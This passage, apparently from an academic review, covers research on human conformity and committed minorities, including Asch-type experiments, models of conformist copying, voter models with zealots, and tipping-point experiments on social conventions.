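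A single opponent hardly affected the answers. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6 per cent and three to 31.8 per cent, but larger majorities added little. One ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual rate. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when one of the instructed students dissented by picking an even worse line than the majority's. When a truthful ally went over to the majority after six trials, errors rose back to about their usual rate. They rose less when he left for an appointment with the dean instead.

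These numbers allow a rough test of the equation for the average choice. Let +1 stand for the right line. An error rate of 0.7 per cent without a majority and 36.8 per cent at m = -1 implies that βh is about 2.5 and βJ about 2.2. One ally among seven other people moves m from -1 to -0.71, and the equation then predicts an error rate of 14 per cent. Asch found about 9 per cent, so a steep response to the average explains most of the ally's effect. The equation does worse on group size, because one opponent and eight opponents both give m = -1 and so the same predicted error rate. It also treats everyone as alike, although Asch's students differed.

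A clear view of the lines gave the students a strong private incentive to answer correctly, and nearly two thirds of their answers were right even against unanimous opposition. The wrong majority could not have lasted by itself, because if everyone in the room had been free to respond as these students did, most answers would have been right by the next round.

### Being right or fitting in

The students' explanations mix the wish to be right (an informational motive) with the wish to fit in (a normative one). *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) was the first paper to separate the two in this task. It defines normative influence as conforming to another person's positive expectations, those that bring approval or good feeling when met. Someone who repeats an answer she disbelieves is under normative influence. Accepting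 an opponent's word on a fact is an example of informational influence.

Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task in two settings because answering privately should weaken only normative influence. In the first, the student sat with three confederates. In the second, students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Each student judged two series of lines, one with the lines in view and one from memory, and could make at most 24 errors in the majority's direction.

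| Setting | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a pad and then erased | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on signed paper for the experimenter | 1.38 |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors, and Deutsch and Gerard attribute the rest largely to informational influence. But many students had not realized that nobody could identify their answers, so some normative influence probably remained. Asch found a much larger effect when he let 14 students write their answers while the majority spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5 per cent, a third of the usual figure. Even these students felt observed, since all but one assumed that Asch would compare their answers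 with the majority's.

Errors doubled when groups competed for theatre tickets, even though each error, including a copied one, reduced the group's chance of winning. Seven of the 15 students in this setting mentioned a sense of obligation to the others without being asked, while none did in the ordinary anonymous setting. Belonging to a team seems to have strengthened the pull of the majority.

Writing down an answer beforehand reduced the majority's influence on students more than anonymity did. Even a note that nobody else would see reduced errors by a third. Students who had committed themselves on paper rarely switched to the majority's answer, which suggests that the majority influences people partly while they are still making up their minds.

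*Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) combined 125 experiments with Asch's task and found that the effect of majority size depended on where people answered as well as on whether they answered privately. Larger majorities had more influence when people answered publicly and face to face, but less when they answered privately in the same room. When people answered privately in separate booths, larger majorities again had more influence. Only 15 of the experiments used private answers, so this pattern may not be reliable. Bond also notes that Asch's own reports disagree about the size of his largest majority. His 1951 paper gives it as 16, and a reprint a year later gives it as 10 to 15.

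### Other places and later decades

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments on 4,627 people in 17 countries. On average, people followed the wrong majority 29 per cent of the time, and the figure ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Experiments that copied Asch's materials and used live confederates averaged 25 per cent. Conformity was higher in countries whose people put more weight on the group than on the individual, and in the United States it had fallen since the 1950s. People also conformed less when the majority's error was larger or when its members belonged to a different group. Hiding people's answers from the majority made no significant difference, though only 14 of the experiments did this.

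The decline has not continued everywhere. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and placed each with five confederates. On the six trials where the confederates were wrong, participants who were not paid for accuracy followed them 33 per cent of the time. The rate varied from 10 per cent on one trial to 47 per cent on another, so any single figure depends a good deal on which lines are used.

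They then asked the same groups five yes-or-no political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, and assigned the confederates' answers at random. On the union question, 72 per cent of the participants said yes after hearing five people say yes, compared with 29 per cent after hearing five people say no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

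This figure differs slightly from an error rate, because political opinions have no right answer. Suppose a share c of people repeat whatever the group says and the rest give their own opinion. Then the gap between the two versions and the error rate on the lines both equal c. Under this assumption, the two results are close. But the participants were strangers answering general questions that some may never have considered, and nobody checked whether they still held the same opinions afterwards.

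Personality explained almost none of the variation in conformity. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and the "Big Five" personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly linked to conformity, with more open people conforming less. The questionnaire had only two questions for each Big Five trait, so the study could have missed weak links. Still, the large differences among Asch's students remain mostly unexplained.

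### What payment for accuracy does

Participants in Asch's experiment lost nothing by answering wrongly, so Franzen and Mader offered half their own participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer. This lowered the error rate from 33 to 25 per cent, but most of the effect remained at these small stakes.

Paying people for accuracy can also increase conformity. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, had people identify figures they had seen earlier while two confederates gave wrong answers. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity on easy versions, to 15 per cent, but raised it on hard ones. A person who wants to be right, and doesn't know that the other two are answering wrongly on purpose, has good reason to trust her own eyes when the picture is clear and two agreeing witnesses when it isn't.

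This also helps explain other results that look contradictory. According to Franzen and Mader's review, Bhanot and Williamson paid 391 people for correct answers to trivia questions, showed them the most popular answer to each, and found that payment increased agreement with it. Following the majority is sensible for someone who is paid to be right and doesn't know the answer. Fujita and Mori found that individual payment removed conformity on the line task, but only ten people were in that condition. Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on the studies in which payment increased conformity. Task difficulty seems a better explanation for the conflicting results, at least for those of Baron and colleagues, who found in one experiment that payment could either increase or reduce conformity.

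Payment is therefore a poor way to separate the two motives unless the researcher also knows how good people's own evidence is. Paying people gives them a reason to resist social pressure, but also a reason to take other people's answers seriously.

### Following a 60 per cent majority more than 60 per cent of the time

Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how behaviour spreads by copying, use "conformity" in a stricter sense. If 60 per cent of a population choose A, a newcomer who copies one person at random chooses A with probability 0.6. Most psychologists would say that she tends to follow the majority, but *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* counts a newcomer as conformist only if her probability of choosing A exceeds 0.6. Copying in this strict sense is usually called *conformist transmission*, and it enlarges whatever majority exists.

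One common formula makes the probability of choosing A equal to

x^f / [x^f + (1 - x)^f],

where x is the share already choosing A and f measures the exaggeration. If f = 1, people copy at random, and the average share does not change. If f is above 1, the curve of responses is S-shaped. It lies below x when A is in the minority and above x when A is in the majority.

Boyd and Richerson, who introduced the idea, used a different curve, which *Conformity in mate choice* gives as

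x + Dx(1 - x)(2x - 1),

with D between 0 and 1. At D = 1 this is the chance that A wins a vote among three people picked at random, so a newcomer can produce the curve by looking at three people and copying the majority. Its slope at an even split is only 1.5, and it cannot describe people who detect and follow a narrow majority in a large crowd.

Small exaggerations add up if each round of newcomers copies the one before. In the following table, 60 per cent choose A at the start, the population is very large, and nobody has a private incentive to choose either option.

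| How people respond | Share choosing A in the next round | Rounds until 99 per cent choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for the average choice, βJ = 0.8 | 58% | never, because the majority fades |
| Copying one person at random (f = 1) | 60% | never, because the share stays the same |
| Slight exaggeration (f = 1.1) | 61% | 26 |
| Copying the majority of three people | 65% | 6 |
| Strong exaggeration (f = 2) | 69% | 4 |

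At an even split, the slope is f in the first formula and βJ in the equation for the average choice. The threshold in both is a slope of 1, so strict conformity near an even split is exactly the condition for two self-sustaining majorities in the equation for the average choice. As the first row shows, people can follow the majority more often than not and still not meet this condition.

Asch's students do not meet the strict definition, because they followed a 100 per cent majority only 37 per cent of the time. We can infer little from this about how they would have copied without evidence of their own, but it does show that a high rate of errors under pressure is not evidence that a population will become uniform.

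A strong response can also come from a wish to be right rather than a wish to fit in. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* gives a statistical reason for this, which is that following a majority works very well if people choose independently and do better than chance. Suppose 100 people each choose on a private signal that is right 55 per cent of the time, and 60 of them choose A. The 20 extra signals for A make the odds that it is right about 55 to 1. Anyone who knew this and wanted only to be right would choose A nearly every time. Henrich and Boyd, in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, build on a similar argument about natural selection, that a tendency to acquire the most common local behaviour can be an advantage in an environment that varies from place to place.

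Experiments that looked for the S-shape have found it in some people. In *Conformists and Mavericks*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2008) had players choose repeatedly between two technologies, one of which paid more on average. One group saw their own payoffs, while a second group saw only how many of the first had chosen each technology. Part of the second group followed a conformist curve and earned much more than the rest, who ignored this information, so an average over the second group would describe neither kind of player.

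Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Human Social Learning*, found that people relied more on others when the group was larger, when its members agreed more, when the task was harder and when they themselves were less confident in their own answer. The slope of the curve therefore depends partly on the situation, so a value estimated from one task may not hold in another.

Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, tested how people respond to a majority outside the laboratory. Zoo visitors could answer a question on a card by writing or drawing, and the researchers varied the proportion of written and drawn cards already on display. The share of visitors who wrote rose roughly in a straight line with the share of written cards they saw, with at most a slight S-shape. A weak pull is not surprising here,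 because choosing between writing and drawing involves little risk of being wrong or looking odd.

Inferring the curve from a population's behaviour is harder. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* reports that simulated populations can produce an S-shape without any conformist copying, for example if everyone copies the same few people or tends to dislike one option. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* argues that an S-shape is nonetheless good evidence of conformist copying. Experiments in which researchers decide what each person sees largely avoid both this dispute and a broader difficulty with field data.

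### Why agreement is not evidence of influence

Pupils whose classmates smoke are more likely to smoke. Manski (1993) distinguishes three possible reasons in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Pupils may respond to one another's smoking. They may respond to their classmates' backgrounds, for example because parents who smoke leave cigarettes within reach of visiting friends. Or the whole class may live near a shop that sells cigarettes to children, in which case the pupils are not influencing one another. Friends may also have chosen one another because they were already alike.

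Even a researcher who could rule out the shop and the choice of friends would have trouble with the other two explanations. Let y be a pupil's chance of smoking and z equal 1 if her parents smoke and 0 otherwise, and let Y and Z be the class averages. Suppose that

y = a + bY + kZ + dz,

where b is the influence of classmates' smoking, k that of their parents, and d that of her own parents. Averaging over the class gives Y = [a + (k + d)Z] / (1 - b). The class's smoking is thus entirely determined by its parents' smoking, and putting this back into the first equation gives

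y = a/(1 - b) + dz + [(k + bd)/(1 - b)]Z.

Data of this kind, however plentiful, determine d and the whole expression in front of Z, but not b and k separately. Suppose d and the expression are both 0.1. Then b could be 0.5 and k zero, or b could be zero and k 0.1. A campaign that directly lowers everyone's chance of smoking by 5 percentage points ends up lowering it by 10 in the first case, because pupils respond to one another, but by only 5 in the second.

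Manski calls this the *reflection problem*, because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which one causes the movement. The S-shaped response in Brock and Durlauf's model helps in principle, because Y is then no longer a linear function of Z, but the estimate depends on assuming the correct shape for the curve.

Assigning people to groups at random removes the effect of choosing one's own friends. Dartmouth College assigned first-year roommates more or less at random, and Sacerdote (2001), in *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, found that these roommates influenced each other's decisions to join fraternities. But students may be influenced by a roommate's background as well as by the roommate's choices. To isolate the effect of choices, researchers can instead randomize what people see of others' choices.

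### Songs, comments and dishes

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab study, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with no downloads.

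People were assigned to the eight worlds at random, so differences among the worlds could not come from differences in taste or background. When people saw the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular. Which songs were popular also varied from world to world. One song ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the page. The songs ranked best by the group without counts rarely did badly, and those it ranked worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

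Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity ranking of songs partway through the experiment, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. Most songs kept at least part of their false rank, as one would expect if early majorities sustain themselves. Private tastes were still strong enough to bring the very best songs back up over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

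The counts may have worked mainly by directing attention. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme et al., 2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This is consistent with people using the counts to judge which songs were worth trying, and gives little evidence that they wanted to own what others owned. Visitors were anonymous, so normative influence had little chance to appear.

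In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran the test on a working news site. Over five months and 101,281 comments, they gave randomly selected comments one positive or one negative vote as soon as readers posted them, and left the others alone. An added positive vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average. An added negative vote also attracted more negative votes, but other readers corrected it with positive ones, and the final score was about the same as without it, a difference that a model with equal pressure in both directions would not reproduce.

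Most readers of a comment do not vote, so the 32 per cent increase is relative to a low starting point and does not mean that a single vote changed a third of readers' minds. Surprisingly, the effect lasted through many later votes, even though the one false vote had become a tiny share of the evidence.

Popularity also affects what people buy. Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, gave some tables in a chain of Chinese restaurants a plaque listing the five most popular dishes. Demand for these dishes rose by 13 to 20 per cent. Plaques on other tables named five dishes without calling them popular and had no significant effect, so drawing attention to a dish was not enough to raise demand. *The Power of Social Influence*, a more recent conference paper based on the Bern experiment with 210 people, added a field experiment that also found conformity.

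People may want what others choose because it is probably good or because others have it. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) separated these motives in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*. A Brazilian brokerage offered an investment to one person in a pair of friends or relatives. If the first person wanted to buy, a lottery decided whether they could. The brokerage then made the same offer to the second person. Among those who heard nothing about the first person's choice, 42 per cent bought. The figure was 71 per cent among those who heard that the first person had wanted to buy but had lost the lottery, and 93 per cent among those who heard that the first person had bought the investment.

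The friend's wish to buy was the same evidence about the investment whether he won or lost. The difference between 42 and 71 per cent therefore reflects learning, and the difference between 71 and 93 per cent reflects the appeal of owning what a friend owns. The buyer may want to keep up with the friend, or to have something to talk about with him. The experiment involved only 150 pairs. The two people in each pair knew each other, so the appeal of owning what the other person owns is probably weaker among strangers.

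## What stubbornness is and how much of it changes the outcome

Some of the students who faced Asch's unanimous majority never gave in to it. A few people like this can decide what a whole population does, but how many it takes depends partly on what would make them give in. We can tell little about that from the students' answers, because a student with a 5 per cent chance of giving in on each trial would get through all 12 without an error more than half the time. Her answers would then be the same as those of someone who would never give in to any majority.

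### Ways of resisting a majority

Suppose a woman prefers B while more and more people around her choose A. Her preference may be a type of strength ε, which adds to her payoff from B as a private incentive would. She then gains 2(Jm - ε) plus noise by choosing A instead of B, so the majority outweighs her type once Jm is larger than ε. She may instead be a *zealot*, who never changes her choice but whom others still count when working out what the majority chooses.

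The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed another kind of stubbornness in 1990. In their model an opinion is a number, here between -1 and +1, and each person gives her initial opinion a fixed weight w. Her opinion settles at w times her initial opinion plus (1 - w) times the average opinion of the others.

The table below shows how the woman responds under each rule if β = 2, J = 1, ε = 0.5, w = 0.5 and she starts out entirely in favour of B.

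| Others choosing A | Type: chance that she chooses A | Zealot: chance that she chooses A | Fixed weight: her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 0% | -0.5 |
| 60% | 23% | 0% | -0.4 |
| 75% | 50% | 0% | -0.25 |
| 100% | 88% | 0% | 0 |

When everyone else opposes her, the woman with a type usually gives in, the zealot does not, and the woman whose initial opinion has a fixed weight ends up with an opinion exactly midway between the two options. If she had to choose the option nearer to her opinion, a weight below one half would make her behave like someone with a type, and she would switch at any m above w/(1 - w). With a weight above one half she would always choose B, so her recorded choices would look like a zealot's even though her opinion had moved.

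Friedkin and Johnsen's rule has no tipping point. If everyone responds to the population's average opinion, that average settles at the mean of the initial opinions, weighted by each person's w. For example, if half the population starts at +1 with a weight of 0.4 and the other half at -1 with a weight of 0.1, the average settles at 0.6. Even those who started at -1 end up leaning towards A, at 0.44. Slightly different weights would change the average only slightly.

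People can also be stubborn simply by reconsidering less often. In the *voter model*, which physicists use as a baseline, each person occasionally picks someone at random and copies that person's choice. A finite population eventually becomes unanimous, and the chance that it settles on A equals A's initial share. In *Heterogeneous Voter Models*, Masuda, Gibert and Redner (2010) let people reconsider at different rates and found that each person's influence on the outcome is proportional to the average time between her reconsiderations. If ten people at A reconsider a hundredth as often as ninety people at B, the population has a 92 per cent chance of ending at A, even though nobody prefers A.

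### Opposed types in the equation for the average choice

Now suppose that half the population has a type of strength ε in favour of A, the other half has an equally strong type in favour of B, and there is no shared incentive (h = 0). The two halves respond to the same average, but each with its own S-shaped curve, so the equation becomes

m = ½{tanh[β(Jm + ε)] + tanh[β(Jm - ε)]}.

An even split is again an equilibrium, and it lasts if the slope of the response at m = 0 is below 1. That slope is now

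βJ[1 - tanh²(βε)].

With β = 2 and J = 1, the slope is 2 without types, 1.12 when ε = 0.4 and 0.84 when ε = 0.5. Stronger types lower the slope because they leave fewer people close to indifference, and only those people change their choices in response to a small imbalance.

| Strength of types (ε) | Stable shares choosing A | Share of people preferring B who choose A when A has the majority |
|---|---|---|
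| 0.4 | 7% or 93% | 86% |
| 0.46 | 12%, 50% or 88% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | no such majority |

When stubbornness (ε) is 0.4, a majority can form, and most of the people who prefer the other option can join it. When ε is 0.5, the population always returns to an even split, in which 88 per cent of people choose the option they prefer.

At ε = 0.46 the outcome depends on the starting point. A population that starts near an even split stays there, but one in which more than about 65 per cent choose A moves to 88 per cent. An even split and a majority are both possible when ε is between about 0.44 and 0.485. Just below 0.485, a majority still contains about 80 per cent of the population, but if types are slightly stronger, it collapses to 50 per cent. This sudden collapse happens only if βJ is above 1.5. If conformity is weaker, a majority shrinks gradually to an even split as types grow stronger.

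Physicists use this equation to describe magnets. In the *random-field Ising model*, each atom points up or down, its neighbours pull it towards their own direction, and a fixed local field pulls it one way or the other. The neighbours' pull corresponds to J, the local field to a person's type and the temperature to 1/β. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) reports that, when local fields take two opposite values, the model has a "tricritical point", which separates the gradual change from the abrupt one. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) applies the same model to decisions under social pressure, with a common incentive that changes over time. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) studies the version without noise, in which people always choose the option that gives them more.

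A majority that cannot last may still take a long time to disappear. Suppose everyone starts at A with ε = 0.5, and people respond each round to the previous round's average. After eight rounds, 83 per cent still choose A, so someone who stopped watching then could easily conclude that the majority was stable.

### Weak preferences among people who copy

In the conformist equation, weak types make little difference to a strong majority, but they matter much more if people copy one another at random. Masuda and colleagues also introduced the *partisan voter model*, in which each person has a lasting preference. When she meets someone who has chosen differently, she switches with a probability proportional to 1 + b if switching takes her to her preferred option and 1 - b if it takes her away. This is the ordinary voter model when b = 0, and when b = 1 she never leaves her preferred option once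 she reaches it.

Suppose half the people prefer each option and nearly everyone is at A. Someone who strays to B and prefers A soon returns, but someone who prefers B stays longer, and others may copy her in the meantime. On average, each person at B leads

(1 + b²)/(1 - b²)

others to join her before she returns to A. This is about 1.67 when b = 0.5 and 1.02 when b = 0.1. It is above 1 for any b above 0, so in a very large population even the weakest preferences undo a consensus. The population moves to an even split in which a share (1 + b)/2 of people hold their preferred option, which is only 55 per cent when b = 0.1.

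The two models differ because conformists choose the majority option with a probability greater than its share of the population, while copiers choose it with a probability equal to that share. Copying therefore does not counteract a small but persistent influence against the majority.

In a finite population, chance can still bring everyone to the same option, after which nobody has anyone different to copy. Masuda and colleagues found that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so consensus by chance is realistic only in small groups or when preferences are very weak. *Partisan voter model on complex networks* (2026) reports that preferences also keep both options in use on networks.

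*Partisan Voter Model* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2023) analyses a population in which more people prefer one option than the other. Both options survive if the share of people who prefer A is between (1 - b)/2 and (1 + b)/2, where b is the strength of people's attachment to their preferences. Outside this range, everyone ends up choosing the more widely preferred option. Within it, A's lead over B in choices equals its lead in preferences divided by b. If 52 per cent of people prefer A, 70 per cent choose it when b = 0.1, but only 54 per cent when b = 0.5. Choices therefore match preferences more closely when people are more strongly attached to their preferences.

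### Zealots among people who copy

Return to the ordinary voter model, and let z₊ and z₋ be the shares of the population who are zealots for A and for B. Let s be the share who are free to change, and x the share who are free and currently choose A. A free person at B switches when she happens to copy someone at A, who may be free or a zealot. The rate of switching to A is therefore (s - x)(x + z₊), and the rate of switching back is x(s - x + z₋). Most terms cancel when one subtracts the second from the first, which leaves

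sz₊ - x(z₊ + z₋).

Setting this to zero gives the long-run result. Among free people, and so in the whole population, the share choosing A is

z₊/(z₊ + z₋),

which is A's share of the zealots. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, express the same result as an average choice of (z₊ - z₋)/(z₊ + z₋). If 3 per cent of people are zealots for A and 1 per cent are zealots for B, 75 per cent of the population ends up at A, however many people started there. Every free person copied her choice from someone, who copied it from someone else, and if one traces the chain back far enough it ends at a zealot.

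The total number of zealots affects how fast the population approaches its long-run average and how much it fluctuates. With 4 per cent zealots, the distance from that average halves about every 17 rounds, where a round gives each person one chance to copy on average. The size of the fluctuations depends on the number of zealots, not on their share of the population. With one zealot on each side, every division of a large population is equally likely in the long run. With fifty on each side, the share choosing A stays between about 45 and 55 per cent two thirds of the time, even in a city of a million, though these zealots would need about 10,000 rounds to bring a lopsided population of that size most of the way to an even split.

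Mobilia and colleagues compare these fluctuations with American presidential elections, in which the winner's share of the vote ranged from 48 to 61 per cent. The resemblance is weak evidence for zealots, because two parties that keep adjusting their programmes to win votes would also produce close elections.

If all the zealots are on one side and nobody else has a preference, any share of them brings a large population of copiers to unanimity. Opposed types make this harder. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, added zealots to the partisan voter model and found that unanimity requires a share of zealots above

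2b²/(1 + b²).

This is 2 per cent when b = 0.1 and 40 per cent when b = 0.5. The formula follows from the number of people who join each person who strays from the majority. Zealots cannot join, so this number is proportional to the share of people who are not zealots, and unanimity lasts when the number is below 1.

Zealots may be unable to bring the rest of a population to unanimity if small minorities have disproportionate influence. Suppose a group's influence is its share of the population raised to the power f. If f = 0.5, a minority of 1 per cent has an influence of 10 per cent, and Kitching and colleagues show that no share of zealots, however large, produces unanimity in such a voter model. If f is above 1, a large enough share always can. They cite estimates of f of 0.24 and 0.46 from psychological experiments and 1.31 from work on languages, so the available measurements do not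 settle which case is typical.

### Inflexible people under majority rule

Zealots are less powerful under majority rule than under copying, but a small minority of them can still win. *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) models a population divided at random into groups of three. Everyone except the zealots, or "inflexibles", adopts the majority choice in their group. The population then forms new groups and repeats the process.

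Let P be the share choosing A and a the share who are inflexible in favour of A, and suppose nobody is inflexible in favour of B. A group with three people for A, or two for A and one for B, ends up entirely at A. This contributes P³ + 3P²(1 - P) to the next round's share. A group with one person for A and two for B ends up at B, except that an inflexible person stays at A. Such people contribute a(1 - P)², since that is the chance of being inflexible and meeting two people for B. The next share is therefore

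3P² - 2P³ + a(1 - P)².

The share stops changing if everyone is at A (P = 1) or if

2P² - (1 + a)P + a = 0.

This second equation has solutions only if (1 + a)² is at least 8a. Since a is a share below 1, it can be at most 3 - 2√2, or about 17 per cent. With a = 0.1, the solutions are 0.115 and 0.435. If A starts with less than 43.5 per cent, its support settles at 11.5 per cent, and if it starts with more, it wins everyone. When a is above 17 per cent, there are no solutions, and A wins from any starting point.

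A may take a long time to win. If 20 per cent of people inflexibly support A and nobody else does at first, A needs 15 rounds to gain a majority. Its growth is slow because 20 per cent is only just above the level at which A can no longer remain a stable minority. Galam and Jacobs suggest that 15 rounds might take many months, in which case an election could come first.

The threshold changes when the other side also has inflexible people. If both sides have the same share of them, either side can keep a majority as long as that share is below 25 per cent. Above 25 per cent, the population always ends evenly divided. When both sides have many inflexible people, a smaller lead in their number is enough to guarantee a majority. If 15 per cent of the population is inflexible for B, A needs a lead of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 17 points if B has no inflexible people.

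*Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* finds a similar pattern in a different model with rival committed groups. The extra commitment one side needs to tip the population shrinks as the other side's committed group grows. Once that group exceeds a critical size, the tipping point disappears, and the first side gains support only gradually as it adds committed people.

### Committed minorities in the laboratory

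Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. The pair earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and did not know how large the group was.

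Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one and made up between 15 and 35 per cent of the group. The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one group below 25 per cent confederates and one at or above it. All five groups below 25 per cent kept the old name, and on average only 6 per cent of their ordinary members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups at or above 25 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more member than the unsuccessful one.

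The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent and the smallest to succeed was 25 per cent, so the tipping point in these groups probably lay between the two. Ten groups are too few to locate it more precisely, especially as one person is 4 per cent of a group of 25.

Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each person remembers her last few partners and chooses the name that would have matched most of them. With a memory of about 12 partners, the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of individual choices and predicted a tipping point of 24.3 per cent in large populations. A committed quarter of the population can change the majority's choice because each person sees only a small sample. If 25 per cent of possible partners are committed and the rest use the old name, about one person in 70 will find that at least seven of her last 12 partners were committed. She then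 switches, so others become more likely to meet the new name. Below the tipping point, people who switch return to the old name faster than they convert others.

Andreoni and colleagues used no confederates in their experiment on changing preferences, introduced in an earlier section. They divided 1,020 students among 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. If they chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for the one whose colour was less common. At first, everyone was paid more for choosing blue, and every society adopted it. The experimenters then changed the payments one member at a time, until everyone was paid more for choosing green.

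In this experiment, someone who prefers green and does not expect to influence others gains by choosing it only once enough people do. The tipping threshold is the share of people needed, which equals one half minus half the ratio of the benefit of green to the maximum penalty. A larger benefit or a smaller penalty therefore lowers the threshold.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
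|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

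The threshold model predicts change when the threshold is below 35 per cent and no change when it is above. It was right for 96 per cent of the 24 societies in the first four rows. The other rows show that the threshold alone does not determine the outcome. A poll changed nobody's payoffs, but people learned from it that most others also wanted green, and five of the six societies then changed. Faster feedback may have discouraged people who moved early by showing them at once that hardly anyone had followed.

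Unlike Centola's confederates, the people who started a change in these societies were not told to persist. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in societies that did change. This kind of stubbornness lowers earnings, so how many people show it depends on the size of the penalty as well as on personality.

### Why tipping points differ

Andreoni and colleagues' 35 per cent is the highest threshold at which enough volunteers are likely to come forward, while Centola and colleagues' 25 per cent is the share of people who must stay committed whatever they lose by it. The two results are compatible, and Andreoni and colleagues report that their model also correctly predicts the outcome in all ten of Centola's groups.

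Theoretical thresholds differ mainly because they depend on how closely people follow the majority they see. The following table gives the share of a large population that must be zealots for one option before a majority for the other option can no longer last among everyone else. These thresholds apply when neither option has a private advantage.

| How the other people choose | Share of zealots needed |
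|---|---|
| Copy one person at random | any |
| Equation for the average choice, βJ = 1.2 | 3% |
| Equation for the average choice, βJ = 2 | 16% |
| Majority rule in groups of three | 17% |
| Majority of the last 12 partners | 24% |
| Equation for the average choice, βJ = 4 | 29% |
| Always follow the majority of the whole population | 50% |

People who sample few others, or respond weakly to what they see, often leave the majority by accident, and zealots can build on these departures. When everyone else always knows and follows the overall majority, there are no accidental departures, so zealots must outnumber everyone else. The effect of small samples also helps explain why an earlier model of linguistic conventions predicted a threshold of 10 per cent zealots, which Centola and colleagues' results contradict. People in that model can hold two names at once and drop one after a single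 successful conversation, so their memory is much shorter than the 12 partners that best fitted the experiment.

Attachment to the old option raises the threshold. In the equation with βJ = 2, the share of zealots needed rises from 16 to 22 per cent if everyone has the same private incentive to keep the old option, strong enough that 60 per cent would choose it if they ignored one another. Centola's participants had no reason to care which name they used, as long as it matched. Centola and colleagues expect real attachments to create extra resistance, although a bias towards the established name raised the threshold only slightly in their model. They say that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold.

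A measured threshold also depends on how long the researchers wait. In the simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a new convention spread quickly when more than 25 per cent of the population was committed to it, and did not spread within 50,000 steps when fewer than 19 per cent were. Between these values, the delay depended heavily on the proportion of "explorers", people quick to take up a rising trend. Researchers running a short experiment would record many of these slow successes as failures.

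Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know how many people are committed to changing a convention. Studies of women in corporate leadership have suggested critical shares of 30 or even 40 per cent, but these are shares of all women in leadership, including any who don't want the change, and they exclude any men who are working for it.

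## Whether it matters that dispositions are fixed or changing

The committed minorities in the previous section consisted of the same people throughout, but resistance can also be spread across a population, with everyone resisting some of the time. Sznajd-Weron, Szwabiński and Weron (2014), in *Is the Person-Situation Debate Important for Agent-Based Modeling and Vice-Versa?*, modelled two groups of 1,000 people. In one, 100 people always acted independently, and in the other, everyone did so 10 per cent of the time, so about the same number acted independently at any given time. The model showed a large difference between the groups as a whole, although Sznajd-Weron had expected none.

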